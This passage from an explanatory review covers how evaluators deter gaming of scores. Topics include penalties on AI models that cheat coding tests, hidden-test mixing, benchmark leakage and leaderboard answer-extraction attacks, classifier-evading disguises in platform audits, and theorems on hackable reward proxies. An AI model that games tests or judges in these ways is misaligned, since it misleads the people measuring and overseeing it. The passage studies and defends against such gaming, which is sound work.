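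### Choosing the strength of the penalty

If α is too small, gaming is still advantageous. Jiang and colleagues measured this by training models with several values of α. Some training problems had tests with a wrong expected answer, so only a shortcut could pass them. The problems used for the results below had correct tests.

| α | Cheats among passes | Honest passes, share of attempts | Honest passes that also passed hidden tests, share of attempts |
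|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 15.6% |

A penalty weight of α = 0.5 had almost no effect. The penalty is α times the detector's score, so a cheat scored at 0.9 still earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, while an honest failure earns nothing. At α = 1 the cheat earns 0.1, and at α = 10 it loses 8. To deter a model that seldom solves the problem, the penalty has to make cheating earn less than an honest failure.

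The last column is the closest to true quality, and it nearly tripled. It also shows that many of the honest passes failed the hidden tests, so the visible tests were still not thorough after the cheating was removed.

If α is too large, an honest solution that the detector mistakenly suspects can earn less than a failed one. At α = 10, for example, an honest solution with a detector score of 0.2 earns −1. This seems to have done little harm to the results in the table, probably because the detector rarely mistook honest work for cheating. But when Wong and colleagues doubled the usual penalty and made it proportional to the detector's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

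The best penalty strength also depends on the detector and the length of training. The results above come from the first 120 steps, but Jiang and colleagues continued some runs to between 260 and 360 steps. At α = 1, cheating in these longer runs fell to zero with their detector but was 50.9% with a rival detector that asks the model whether it responded truthfully and then reads its internal activity. At α = 10, cheating stayed below 1% with both detectors, but with their best detector, honest passes fell from about 30% of attempts in the first 120 steps to about 20% in the longer runs.

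## Mixing in tests the agent cannot aim at

A penalty for suspected gaming works only as well as the measure behind it. An evaluator can also make gaming less profitable without detecting it, by basing part of the score on a hidden test:

score = (1 − π) × public part + π × hidden part

The mixing weight, π, is the hidden part's share of the score. For the hospitals that train a shared AI model, the public part could be accuracy on a published set of patient records, and the hidden part could be accuracy on records the server has never released.

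### What a hidden part does to the gain

If the hidden part responds only to true quality, each unit of gaming in the one-direction model earns (1 − π)r instead of r. The best shift falls from r/k to (1 − π)r/k, and the agent's net gain becomes

((1 − π)r)²/(2k) = (1 − π)²M

where M is the gain without a hidden part. The table uses the earlier values, r = 2 and k = 1.

| Mixing weight π | Best shift | Net gain | Share of original gain |
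|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.62 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1% |

When a hidden part makes up half the score, the gain from gaming falls by three quarters, but the amount of gaming falls only by half. If each hour of drilling replaces an hour of study, the harm to true quality also falls only by half.

Whether the gain falls with the square of 1 − π depends on the cost curve. Suppose an agent can carry out at most 10 units of gaming, each worth 2 and costing 1. Its gain is 10 without a hidden part, 5 when π is 0.25, and zero when π is 0.5. If the units cost nothing, the gain falls only in proportion to 1 − π, and the agent carries out all 10 units at any π below 1. The zero-cost case may be closer to that of an AI model that can restyle an answer with almost no effort.

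Kim and colleagues state a version for many directions at once, in which the remaining gain is at most (1 − π)²M plus a term that grows with how strongly the hidden test rewards true quality. They conclude that gaming falls steadily as π rises, but their bound doesn't show this, because it rises at first when the extra term is large. The term is unnecessary if M counts only gains that come without improvement, since a hidden test that rewards only true quality adds nothing to those gains. Without the term, the bound falls steadily.

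The evaluator can give the hidden test to only some agents. If it picks each agent with probability π and scores those it picks on the hidden test alone, gaming earns the same on average as under a mixed score that gives the hidden test weight π. An agent that cares only about its average payoff, and doesn't know whether the evaluator will pick it, responds the same way to both schemes.

### When agents can game the hidden part too

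An agent that has never seen a hidden test may still guess what its author likes to ask. Suppose the hidden part would by itself offer a gain of M, the same as the public part, but through an unrelated loophole, so that work on one does nothing for the other. The two gains then add up to

(1 − π)²M + π²M

| Mixing weight π | No loophole in the hidden part | Unrelated loopholes | Shared loophole |
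|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the tests' loopholes are unrelated, the gain from gaming is lowest when π is one half. If an evaluator wrongly believes that the hidden test has no loophole and sets π to 0.9, agents keep 82% of the original gain instead of the 1% the evaluator expected.

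If one test is easier to game than the other, it should get less weight, but still some. Suppose gaming the public test offers a gain of 2 and gaming the hidden test a gain of 0.5. The best weight on the hidden test is π = 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which leaves a gain of 0.4, compared with 0.5 if the hidden test were used alone. The small weight on the public test attracts very little gaming and reduces the weight on the hidden test.

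When the same trick works equally well on both parts, each unit of gaming earns (1 − π)r + πr = r, so mixing does not reduce the return to gaming. The fixed response that fooled AI judges is one such trick, because it would work just as well on a second set of questions marked by the same judge.

Most loopholes probably overlap in part. Let c be the overlap between two equally large loopholes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. An even mix then leaves (1 + c)/2 of the gain. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates how developers respond to public and private benchmarks. It sets the similarity between what a private benchmark and its public counterpart reward at 0.85, based on correlations between related benchmarks in data from Epoch AI, a research group. If loopholes overlapped as much, an even mix would leave 92.5% of the gain.

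### How a hidden test becomes public

Suppose 40% of a hidden test leaks, and agents can game the leaked questions as easily as the public ones. If the hidden test is worth half the score, the share of the score that agents cannot game falls from 50% to 30%. The remaining gain from gaming rises from 25% to (1 − 0.3)², or 49%.

Some exposure is hard to avoid, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Questions are more commonly exposed through publication. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a dataset whose creator kept the questions, answers and source reports off the public web until its release. The paper warns that a benchmark no model has seen may become partly contaminated within a few months, as some of it enters models' training data.

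A hidden test can also lose its value without being leaked, because an agent can learn something about the answers from every reported score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores close to 50%. The agent reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that nearly all the sets are slightly better than chance, and then picks the most common answer to each question. The combined answers score about 60%. With 400 submissions they score about 69%, but the agent would still score about 50% on new questions.

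In 2015 the computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind and proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder to resist it. The Ladder reports a new score only if a submission beats the same team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. If the agent's best score is 50% and the margin is five points, a random set of answers has less than one chance in a thousand of changing the reported score, so the agent learns almost nothing about which sets to reverse. But a team with a real improvement of three points learns nothing either. Cynthia Dwork and others proposed another way to reuse a hidden test, drawing on differential privacy, which adds noise to results so that they reveal little about any single item. Kim and colleagues suggest simpler ways for evaluators to disclose less, such as publishing bands instead of exact scores, delaying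 the results, or giving participants only their own.

Some evaluators now keep writing new questions as well. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, has a public release twice a year. Its creators also update a smaller private leaderboard every month, hoping to notice contamination there before it affects the public benchmark. The private version has 216 cases, three for each of 72 disease groups. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, so one month's results could easily fail to show a small change.

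Holding back only part of a benchmark creates the same problem. In the simulation from *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the noise in a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the share of items held out, so a score based on a hidden quarter of the items is twice as noisy as one based on all of them. Developers also learn more slowly from a noisier leaderboard, whether they are trying to game it or to improve.

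### Choosing the weights

So far, gaming has not taken effort away from honest work. When an agent must divide a fixed amount of effort between the two, the right weights can make honest work the better choice, even if every test is public and can be gamed.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider a student who can study, cheat on a test or look up homework answers online. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If the test has a weight of w in the final grade and the homework has 1 − w, an hour earns

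- 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 points by studying
- 3w points by cheating
- 3(1 − w) points by copying

Studying raises both marks, while cheating raises only the test mark and copying raises only the homework mark. Studying is therefore the student's best choice if the test and the homework each count for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If only one of them counts, the student does better by cheating on the test or copying the homework.

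No weights would work if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour. The student could then replace an hour of study with half an hour of each and gain 2.5 points on both the test and the homework, instead of the 2 from studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no switch from the intended activities to unwanted ones would improve the student's marks, some set of weights makes the intended effort the best choice. They also prove that if any rule that never punishes higher marks can induce the intended effort, a weighted sum can too.

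The teacher still has to know how quickly each activity raises each mark, and this may differ between students. Ball's model allows for such differences. In it, the best score underweights a feature because agents differ in their ability to distort it, not because it is easy to distort. If every borrower can add 10 points to a feature, the lender can subtract 10. But if some can add 20 and others nothing, the lender can't tell a good borrower from one who has manipulated the feature.

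Ball's main example has two features that are equally informative before anyone distorts them. In one version, the ability to distort feature 2 varies twice as much between senders as the ability to distort feature 1. Solving Ball's equations for that version gives the weights below. The error is the mean squared difference between the receiver's decision and the sender's quality, scaled so that guessing the average for everyone gives an error of 1.

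| Situation | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can distort anything | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Receiver sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Receiver sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Receiver commits to a rule in advance | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A receiver who could see the features behind the best score would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289. Compared with these, the score overweights feature 1 by about 5% and underweights feature 2 by about 6%. This reweighting recovers only about 1% of the accuracy lost to distortion, while committing to a rule in advance recovers about 5%. The benefit could be larger in other cases, but here a single feature that nobody could distort would probably help far more than better weights.

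*Deterring gaming with imperfect evaluation methods* (Eisenkopf, 2006) suggests combining a test that agents can manipulate with information they can't, to make a broader test. If an agent's score falls when the evaluator adds this information, that suggests gaming, and the size of the fall shows how much.

Suppose the old test makes up 40% of the broader one. A pupil whose true quality is 60 adds 20 points to the old test by drilling. The pupil scores 80 on it and 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68 on the broader test. The evaluator can recover the true figure:

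(68 − 0.4 × 80) ÷ 0.6 = 60

This gives the broader test a weight of 1.67 and the old test a weight of −0.67, which in effect removes the public part from the mix and sets π to 1.

The subtraction makes random errors larger. If both tests have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 9 points, which would rise to 32 if the old test made up 80% of the broader one. The negative weight on the old test can also create a new way to game the estimate. If pupils can do badly on the old test without affecting their score on the broader one, each point they lose on purpose adds two thirds of a point to the estimate. Eisenkopf gives the example of schools telling pupils to do this, and accepts that the method fails when agents can manipulate one test separately.

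### Random and undisclosed weights

An evaluator can also leave agents unsure how much each test will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the examination would cover. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when this works.

In their model, the evaluator wants balanced effort on two tasks, but only the agent knows which task it finds easier. They prove that no published linear scheme can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if the evaluator lets agents choose from a menu of schemes. Instead, the evaluator can commit to choosing at random between two pay schedules, each of which favours a different task.

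Suppose an agent has 10 hours, and an hour produces 1.1 points on task A or 1 point on task B. If both tasks have a published weight of one half, the agent spends all 10 hours on A and earns 5.5. Now suppose a coin toss decides which task counts. Spending every hour on A still earns 5.5 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average still does that. A risk-averse agent divides its time to avoid the chance of earning nothing. If it values earnings by their square root, it spends 5.2 hours on A and 4.8 on B, and earns either 5.8 or 4.8.

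The evaluator has to compensate agents for the risk that random weights add. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better than random weights if the evaluator already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the evaluator has little need for balanced effort. Random weights are better if the agent only slightly prefers one task, if the agent is very risk-averse and its performance is measured with little noise, or if spreading effort over both tasks would do little to average out the noise.

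Consistent with this, Ball finds that when agents are not risk-averse, random weights add error to the decision and do not discourage distortion. A model trained to maximise its average reward resembles such an agent, so randomly reweighting tests it already knows probably won't change its behaviour much. This doesn't apply to fresh questions, because the model can't memorise the answers beforehand.

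The case for keeping weights secret is strongest where published weights have led to obvious gaming. *U.S. News* ranked law schools by a published formula. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 *U.S. News* signalled that it would stop being "totally transparent" about its methods.

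Secrecy can also hurt honest agents, who may not know what to improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out a secret rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who already understand the rule. Ball notes that secrecy may improve accuracy if it reduces everyone's return from distortion equally, but may reduce accuracy if agents form different beliefs about the rule, because their distortions will then vary more and be harder to correct for.

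An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by publishing the method and hiding the questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests AI models on Australian clinical policy, published its method and 30 questions and kept another 112 hidden.

### Gaps between public and hidden scores

If developers train their models on public questions, the models should score higher on those than on comparable hidden ones. Two comparisons from 2026 found no such gap. In October, *AusClinBench* reported that 28 models scored an average of 3.8 percentage points lower on the public questions than on the hidden ones, and only seven scored higher on the public ones.

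This result doesn't rule out that the public questions influenced training. If they were 6 points harder and training on them had added 2 points, the result would look much the same. *AusClinBench* says the comparison is not a test of contamination. Its interval for the gap, 1.5 to 6.3 points, reflects the choice of models but not the choice of questions, which matters a lot when only 30 are public. If the share of models that answer correctly varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for 30 random questions has a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could produce a gap of this size in either direction.

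*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that require several kinds of thinking, compared ability estimates from its public and private questions in May. Across 47 model configurations, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and the typical difference was well below the standard error. No model stood out as doing much better on the public questions. This is good evidence that no model had an unusual advantage there, but weaker evidence that there was no contamination at all. Scales of this kind usually infer a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model had seen the public questions, those questions would look easier.

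Older studies did find that scores dropped on new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models at the time showed little sign of a drop. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems, a pattern that harder questions alone would not explain.

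A 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and others found evidence against overfitting in two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though researchers had reused their tests for years. The team built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

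Comparing models helps to separate the two explanations. Harder questions should lower every model's score, so if most models lose 5 points and one loses 13, its extra 8-point loss needs another explanation. The comparison cannot detect an advantage that all the models share, and harder questions may simply lower weaker models' scores more.

Another check uses timing, since a model whose training data ends before a benchmark's release cannot have learned from the published questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* compares models with different cut-off dates for this reason. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related test that compares results across benchmarks to look for scores inflated after a benchmark's release. Neither check needs a hidden set, but newer models also tend to be better, so the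 evaluator has to estimate how much they would have improved anyway.

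## Guarantees that hold whatever the agent does

How much a penalty or hidden test reduces gaming usually depends on what the agent must give up to game the score, which evaluators seldom know. Some guarantees hold regardless, because they cover every strategy available to the agent, including those it would be foolish to choose.

### Scoring content by its worst version

Regulators in Britain and the EU increasingly treat safety scores as evidence that online platforms protect children from harmful recommendations. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, model an audit in which a classifier gives each item a harm score from 0 to 1. The auditor averages the scores of the items a platform recommends and passes the platform if the average is no higher than a set limit. They define true harm as the share of recommendations that are harmful.

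A platform can often lower an item's score by changing its thumbnail, caption or wording without making the content less harmful. Burnat and Davidson showed this effect with a small invented catalogue.

| Item | Score of original | Score of disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful item 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Harmful item 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Harmful item 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Four harmless items | 0.05 to 0.14 | none |

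If the limit is 0.20, a platform can recommend the disguised version of item 1 every time and pass with an average of 0.15, even though all its recommendations are harmful.

To prevent this, the auditor first groups versions that mean the same thing into classes. It publishes a list of changes it regards as cosmetic, checks whether each pair of versions is equivalent, and links the pairs that pass with enough confidence. Versions connected by a chain of links form a class. In one example, four sentences that express hatred of women in different words belong to the same class.

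The auditor then gives every version the highest score in its class. Both versions of item 1 now score 0.95, so the platform gains nothing by switching. Burnat and Davidson prove that this is the smallest increase that treats equivalent versions alike without lowering any version's score, because the shared score can't be below the highest original score.

The repair also puts a ceiling on true harm. The lowest class score among the harmful items, which Burnat and Davidson call the coverage, is 0.85. Each harmful recommendation therefore adds at least 0.85 to the total, and no harmless one adds less than zero, so

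0.85 × harmful share ≤ average score ≤ 0.20

harmful share ≤ 0.20/0.85 = 0.235

A platform that passes can make at most 23.5% of its recommendations harmful, whatever its costs or motives. Under direct scoring, the lowest score of any harmful version is 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, which doesn't limit the harmful share because a share can't exceed 1.

The 23.5% figure slightly overstates the possible harm, because harmless items also use up some of the limit. The most harm a platform can cause within the limit in this catalogue is 18.75%, by combining item 2 with the lowest-scoring harmless item.

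Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would do if it maximised its own benefit, such as viewing time, under a limit of 0.20. They used this catalogue and 500 random ones, and included a repair that gives each version the average score of its class.

| Scoring method | Ceiling on harm, example catalogue | Actual harm, example catalogue | Average harm, 500 random catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|
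| Each version directly | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| Class average | 42.1% | 14.6% | 26.6% |
| Class maximum | 23.5% | 7.4% | 11.6% |

The class average also removes the gain from switching versions, but it allows more harm. These tests illustrate the theorem and are not evidence about real platforms. Every harmful item in the catalogues had a low-scoring disguise, so direct scoring was bound to do badly.

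### What the ceiling depends on

The auditor has to group versions into the right classes. If it links versions too readily, a chain of small changes can join a harmful item to a harmless one, and if it is too strict about links, disguised versions escape. In a smaller example with six versions, Burnat and Davidson raised the confidence needed for a link from 0.70 to 0.90. This separated the two versions of item 2, and coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.10, which brought back the useless ceiling of 2.0.

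Taking the maximum can also penalise honest platforms. If the classifier's scores for a harmless item vary randomly between versions, the highest score will usually be too high. None of the tests measured this effect, because each harmless item had either one version or versions that all scored the same.

Because labels can also be wrong, Burnat and Davidson add an error term to the ceiling. With a coverage of 0.90, a limit of 0.20 and an 18% chance of error for each version, the ceiling is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18, or about 40%. They warn that an average error rate is not enough, because a platform can direct all its traffic to the few versions with wrong labels.

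The same objection applies to their 18%, which limits the expected error only if the platform chooses its versions without knowing which labels are wrong. If 20 versions each have an independent 18% chance of a wrong label, at least one label will be wrong 98% of the time. A platform that finds a harmful version labelled harmless can recommend only that version. A guarantee against such a platform requires the auditor to check every version, which Burnat and Davidson also give as an option.

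The theorem does not cover kinds of disguise missing from the published list. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) found a similar limit in a score for web pages that AI search engines might cite. The score takes the square root of each feature, so every further quotation or statistic adds less than the one before. They prove a bound on the gain from exaggerating any one feature. In their tests such attacks gained at most 6 points out of 100, though this maximum was measured rather than proven, and unfamiliar kinds of attack evaded the score. Resistance to gaming also doesn't make a score informative, and this one's correlation with which pages the engines cited for a given question was only about 0.11.

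### Proxies that no policy can exploit

The class maximum limits harm, but a platform can still improve its score while doing more harm. Suppose it recommends only the highest-scoring harmless item, for an average score of 0.14. If it switches to item 2 for 10% of recommendations and the lowest-scoring harmless item for the rest, its average falls to 0.13, while harm rises from zero to 10%.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how hard it is to rule out reward hacking entirely. They call a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of the agent's available policies in opposite orders, and unhackable if no such pair exists. An unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is better, but switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

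In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

This second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans any other room. It earns 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time. It earns only 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

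Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens, apart from trivial cases. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. For the robot, that change is to clean the attic slightly less and the kitchen much more.

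The problem remains even after ruling out bad policies. The theorem still applies if the agent uses only policies whose reward is close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, a non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for any true reward. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. A pair of policies must tie before its order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that scores the tied policies equally but doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

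*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. The frequencies with which the policies take each action must not all lie on one line. If the only policies are to clean the attic never, half the time or always, any reward that isn't constant rises or falls steadily along that list. Any two such rewards therefore rank the policies either in the same order or in reverse.

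Even with this correction, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. To find one, an evaluator would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies, and an evaluator who knew that would have less need of a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable when there are only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under that proxy. The proof does not cover other policies that training might produce.

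*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an inaccurate simulator. In any set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, some pair of policies must rank in opposite orders in the simulator and in reality, again apart from trivial cases. Unlike with rewards, limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't always help.

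The paper gets a more useful result by ignoring small disagreements. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator's predicted probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most 1% in total variation distance. If the agent plans about 11 steps ahead, the simulator and reality can disagree by at most 1 point out of a possible 11 on each of two policies. At 100 steps, the limit is about 50 points out of 100, so a guarantee that is strong over short horizons becomes nearly worthless over long ones. Like the 2ε limit for text metrics, this guarantee allows some error so that an evaluator might be able to meet it.

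Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones the agent would never find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition "clearly too restrictive" and instead base their distance penalty on a known correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The theorem is best read as a warning that a proxy alone can almost never guarantee safety. It does not show how often gaming will happen or how much damage it will do.

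### Estimating how much gaming is possible

Most of the other guarantees need numbers from the evaluator. For example, the smallest effective fine depends on G, the gain from gaming. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating such quantities with trial runs. The evaluator first runs the system with honest participants, then has one of them try various ways of gaming, and records how the score and true quality change each time. The largest gain is an estimate of the manipulability index. Kim and colleagues use the ratio version of the index. To estimate M, the evaluator would also have to subtract what each strategy costs the agent.

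The largest gain an evaluator finds is a lower bound, because a real agent may find a better strategy. In the one-direction model with r = 2 and k = 1, an evaluator who tries shifts of 0.5, 1 and 3 finds gains of 0.875, 1.5 and 1.5, but the true maximum is 2. If audits catch half of all gaming, the fine needed to offset a gain of 1.5 is 1.5. With that fine, the best strategy would still earn 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 on average.

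The largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so the evaluator should test the apparent winner again on fresh data before treating its gain as a lower bound.

The evaluator estimates how much gaming lowers true quality by comparing an honest run with one in which some participants game. Kim and colleagues did this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten categories. Thirty participants trained a shared model, and in the gaming run 30% of them ignored five categories and tuned their updates to a public test of the other five. Kim and colleagues measured true quality as accuracy on the neglected categories.

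| Measure | Honest run | Gaming run |
|---|---|---|
| Public score | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| True quality | 89.8% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on all ten categories | 87.7% | 88.8% |

The price of gaming was 3.6/89.8, or 4%. It would have been slightly negative if true quality had meant accuracy on all ten categories, so the estimate depends heavily on what the evaluator cares about. It also varies between runs. A later comparison with similar settings gave nearly 6%.

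When trial runs are impossible, an evaluator can use past records to compare periods of known gaming with nearby honest periods, or to see what happened after a rule change. If stricter audits lower the public score a little and raise true quality a lot, agents were probably gaming before. But records include only the gaming that somebody noticed. Kim and colleagues present these estimates as rough lower bounds, and even that requires ruling out other causes for a fall in quality.

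Measuring true quality for every participant may cost too much, so they also tested partial audits. In simulations of six patterns of gaming, they estimated the price from a random sample of participants and compared it with the price calculated from all participants. An estimate above 5% triggered an alarm.

| Share audited | Rank correlation with full data | Standard deviation of estimate, percentage points | False alarms | Missed cases |
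|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 2.2 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.6 | 1 of 6 | 0 |

The estimates became steadier as the audits grew, but the ranking was best at 25%, probably by chance. With six patterns, a correlation of 0.94 means that two neighbours have swapped places, and swapping two patterns that are two places apart reduces it to 0.77. A standard deviation of 2.2 points is large when the value being estimated is around 4% to 6%, so a 10% audit is a poor way to tell whether a system is above or below a 5% threshold. Kim and colleagues attribute the false alarms to cases close to that threshold.

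### Ranking agents by willingness to game

An evaluator who can't measure how much each agent games may still be able to tell who games most. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in American health insurance. The government pays private insurers more for enrollees with more diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses their enrollees don't have. The paper cites an estimate that this costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

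In their model, an insurer whose enrollees have a true diagnosis rate of d* reports a rate of d. In a simple case, its payoff is

d − λ(d − d*)²

where λ measures how reluctant it is to game. This is the one-direction model with r = 1 and k = 2λ, so the insurer adds 1/(2λ) to the true rate.

| Insurer | Reluctance λ | True rate | Reported rate | Rate it would report for insurer 1's enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
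| 1 | 10 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30 | 12% | 13.7% | 6.7% |

Insurer 2 reports more diagnoses, but insurer 1 games three times as much. The government sees only the reported rates, and a rate of 10% could come from an honest insurer with sick enrollees or a dishonest one with healthy enrollees. Chang and colleagues prove that the reported rate gives only a lower limit on λ. Ranking insurers by that limit would wrongly identify insurer 2 as the worse offender.

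They also prove that the correct order can be recovered from what each insurer would report for the same people, as in the last column. Nobody observes this directly, so they estimate it by comparing similar enrollees at different insurers. The evaluator doesn't need to know the cost of gaming, but the method assumes that all insurers face the same rewards and the same shape of cost curve. It also assumes that the data include every relevant difference between enrollees, that any kind of enrollee could be with any insurer, and that gaming explains all remaining differences in reporting. The last assumption is hard to accept, since an insurer that is better at finding undiagnosed diabetes would appear to be gaming.

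Chang and colleagues ran simulations that met these assumptions, with 20 agents and seven audits, and measured what share of the five worst offenders each method found. When the agents' populations differed strongly, the researchers' best method found 86% on average, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records and an expected 35% for choosing at random. When the populations were alike, their method had no advantage over the standard one.

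They then applied the method to 37,893 people in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Data from private insurers were not widely available, so they studied healthcare providers, who also have a reason to record extra diagnoses. They treated each state as one agent and compared diabetes diagnoses in 2019, adjusting for demographics and diagnoses from 2018.

Nobody knows the true ranking, so Chang and colleagues compared theirs with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of gaming more. But the correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.29, and only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05. With 104 statistics, chance alone would produce two or three positive correlations that strong.

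The adjustment may also hide some gaming. If a provider exaggerated diagnoses in 2018 as well, its patients would look sicker at the start, and its high rate in 2019 would seem more justified. Chang and colleagues recommend testing such rankings alongside existing audits before anyone acts on them. A ranking can help auditors decide whom to audit first, but it can't show that anyone is gaming, because some agent would rank first even if all were honest.
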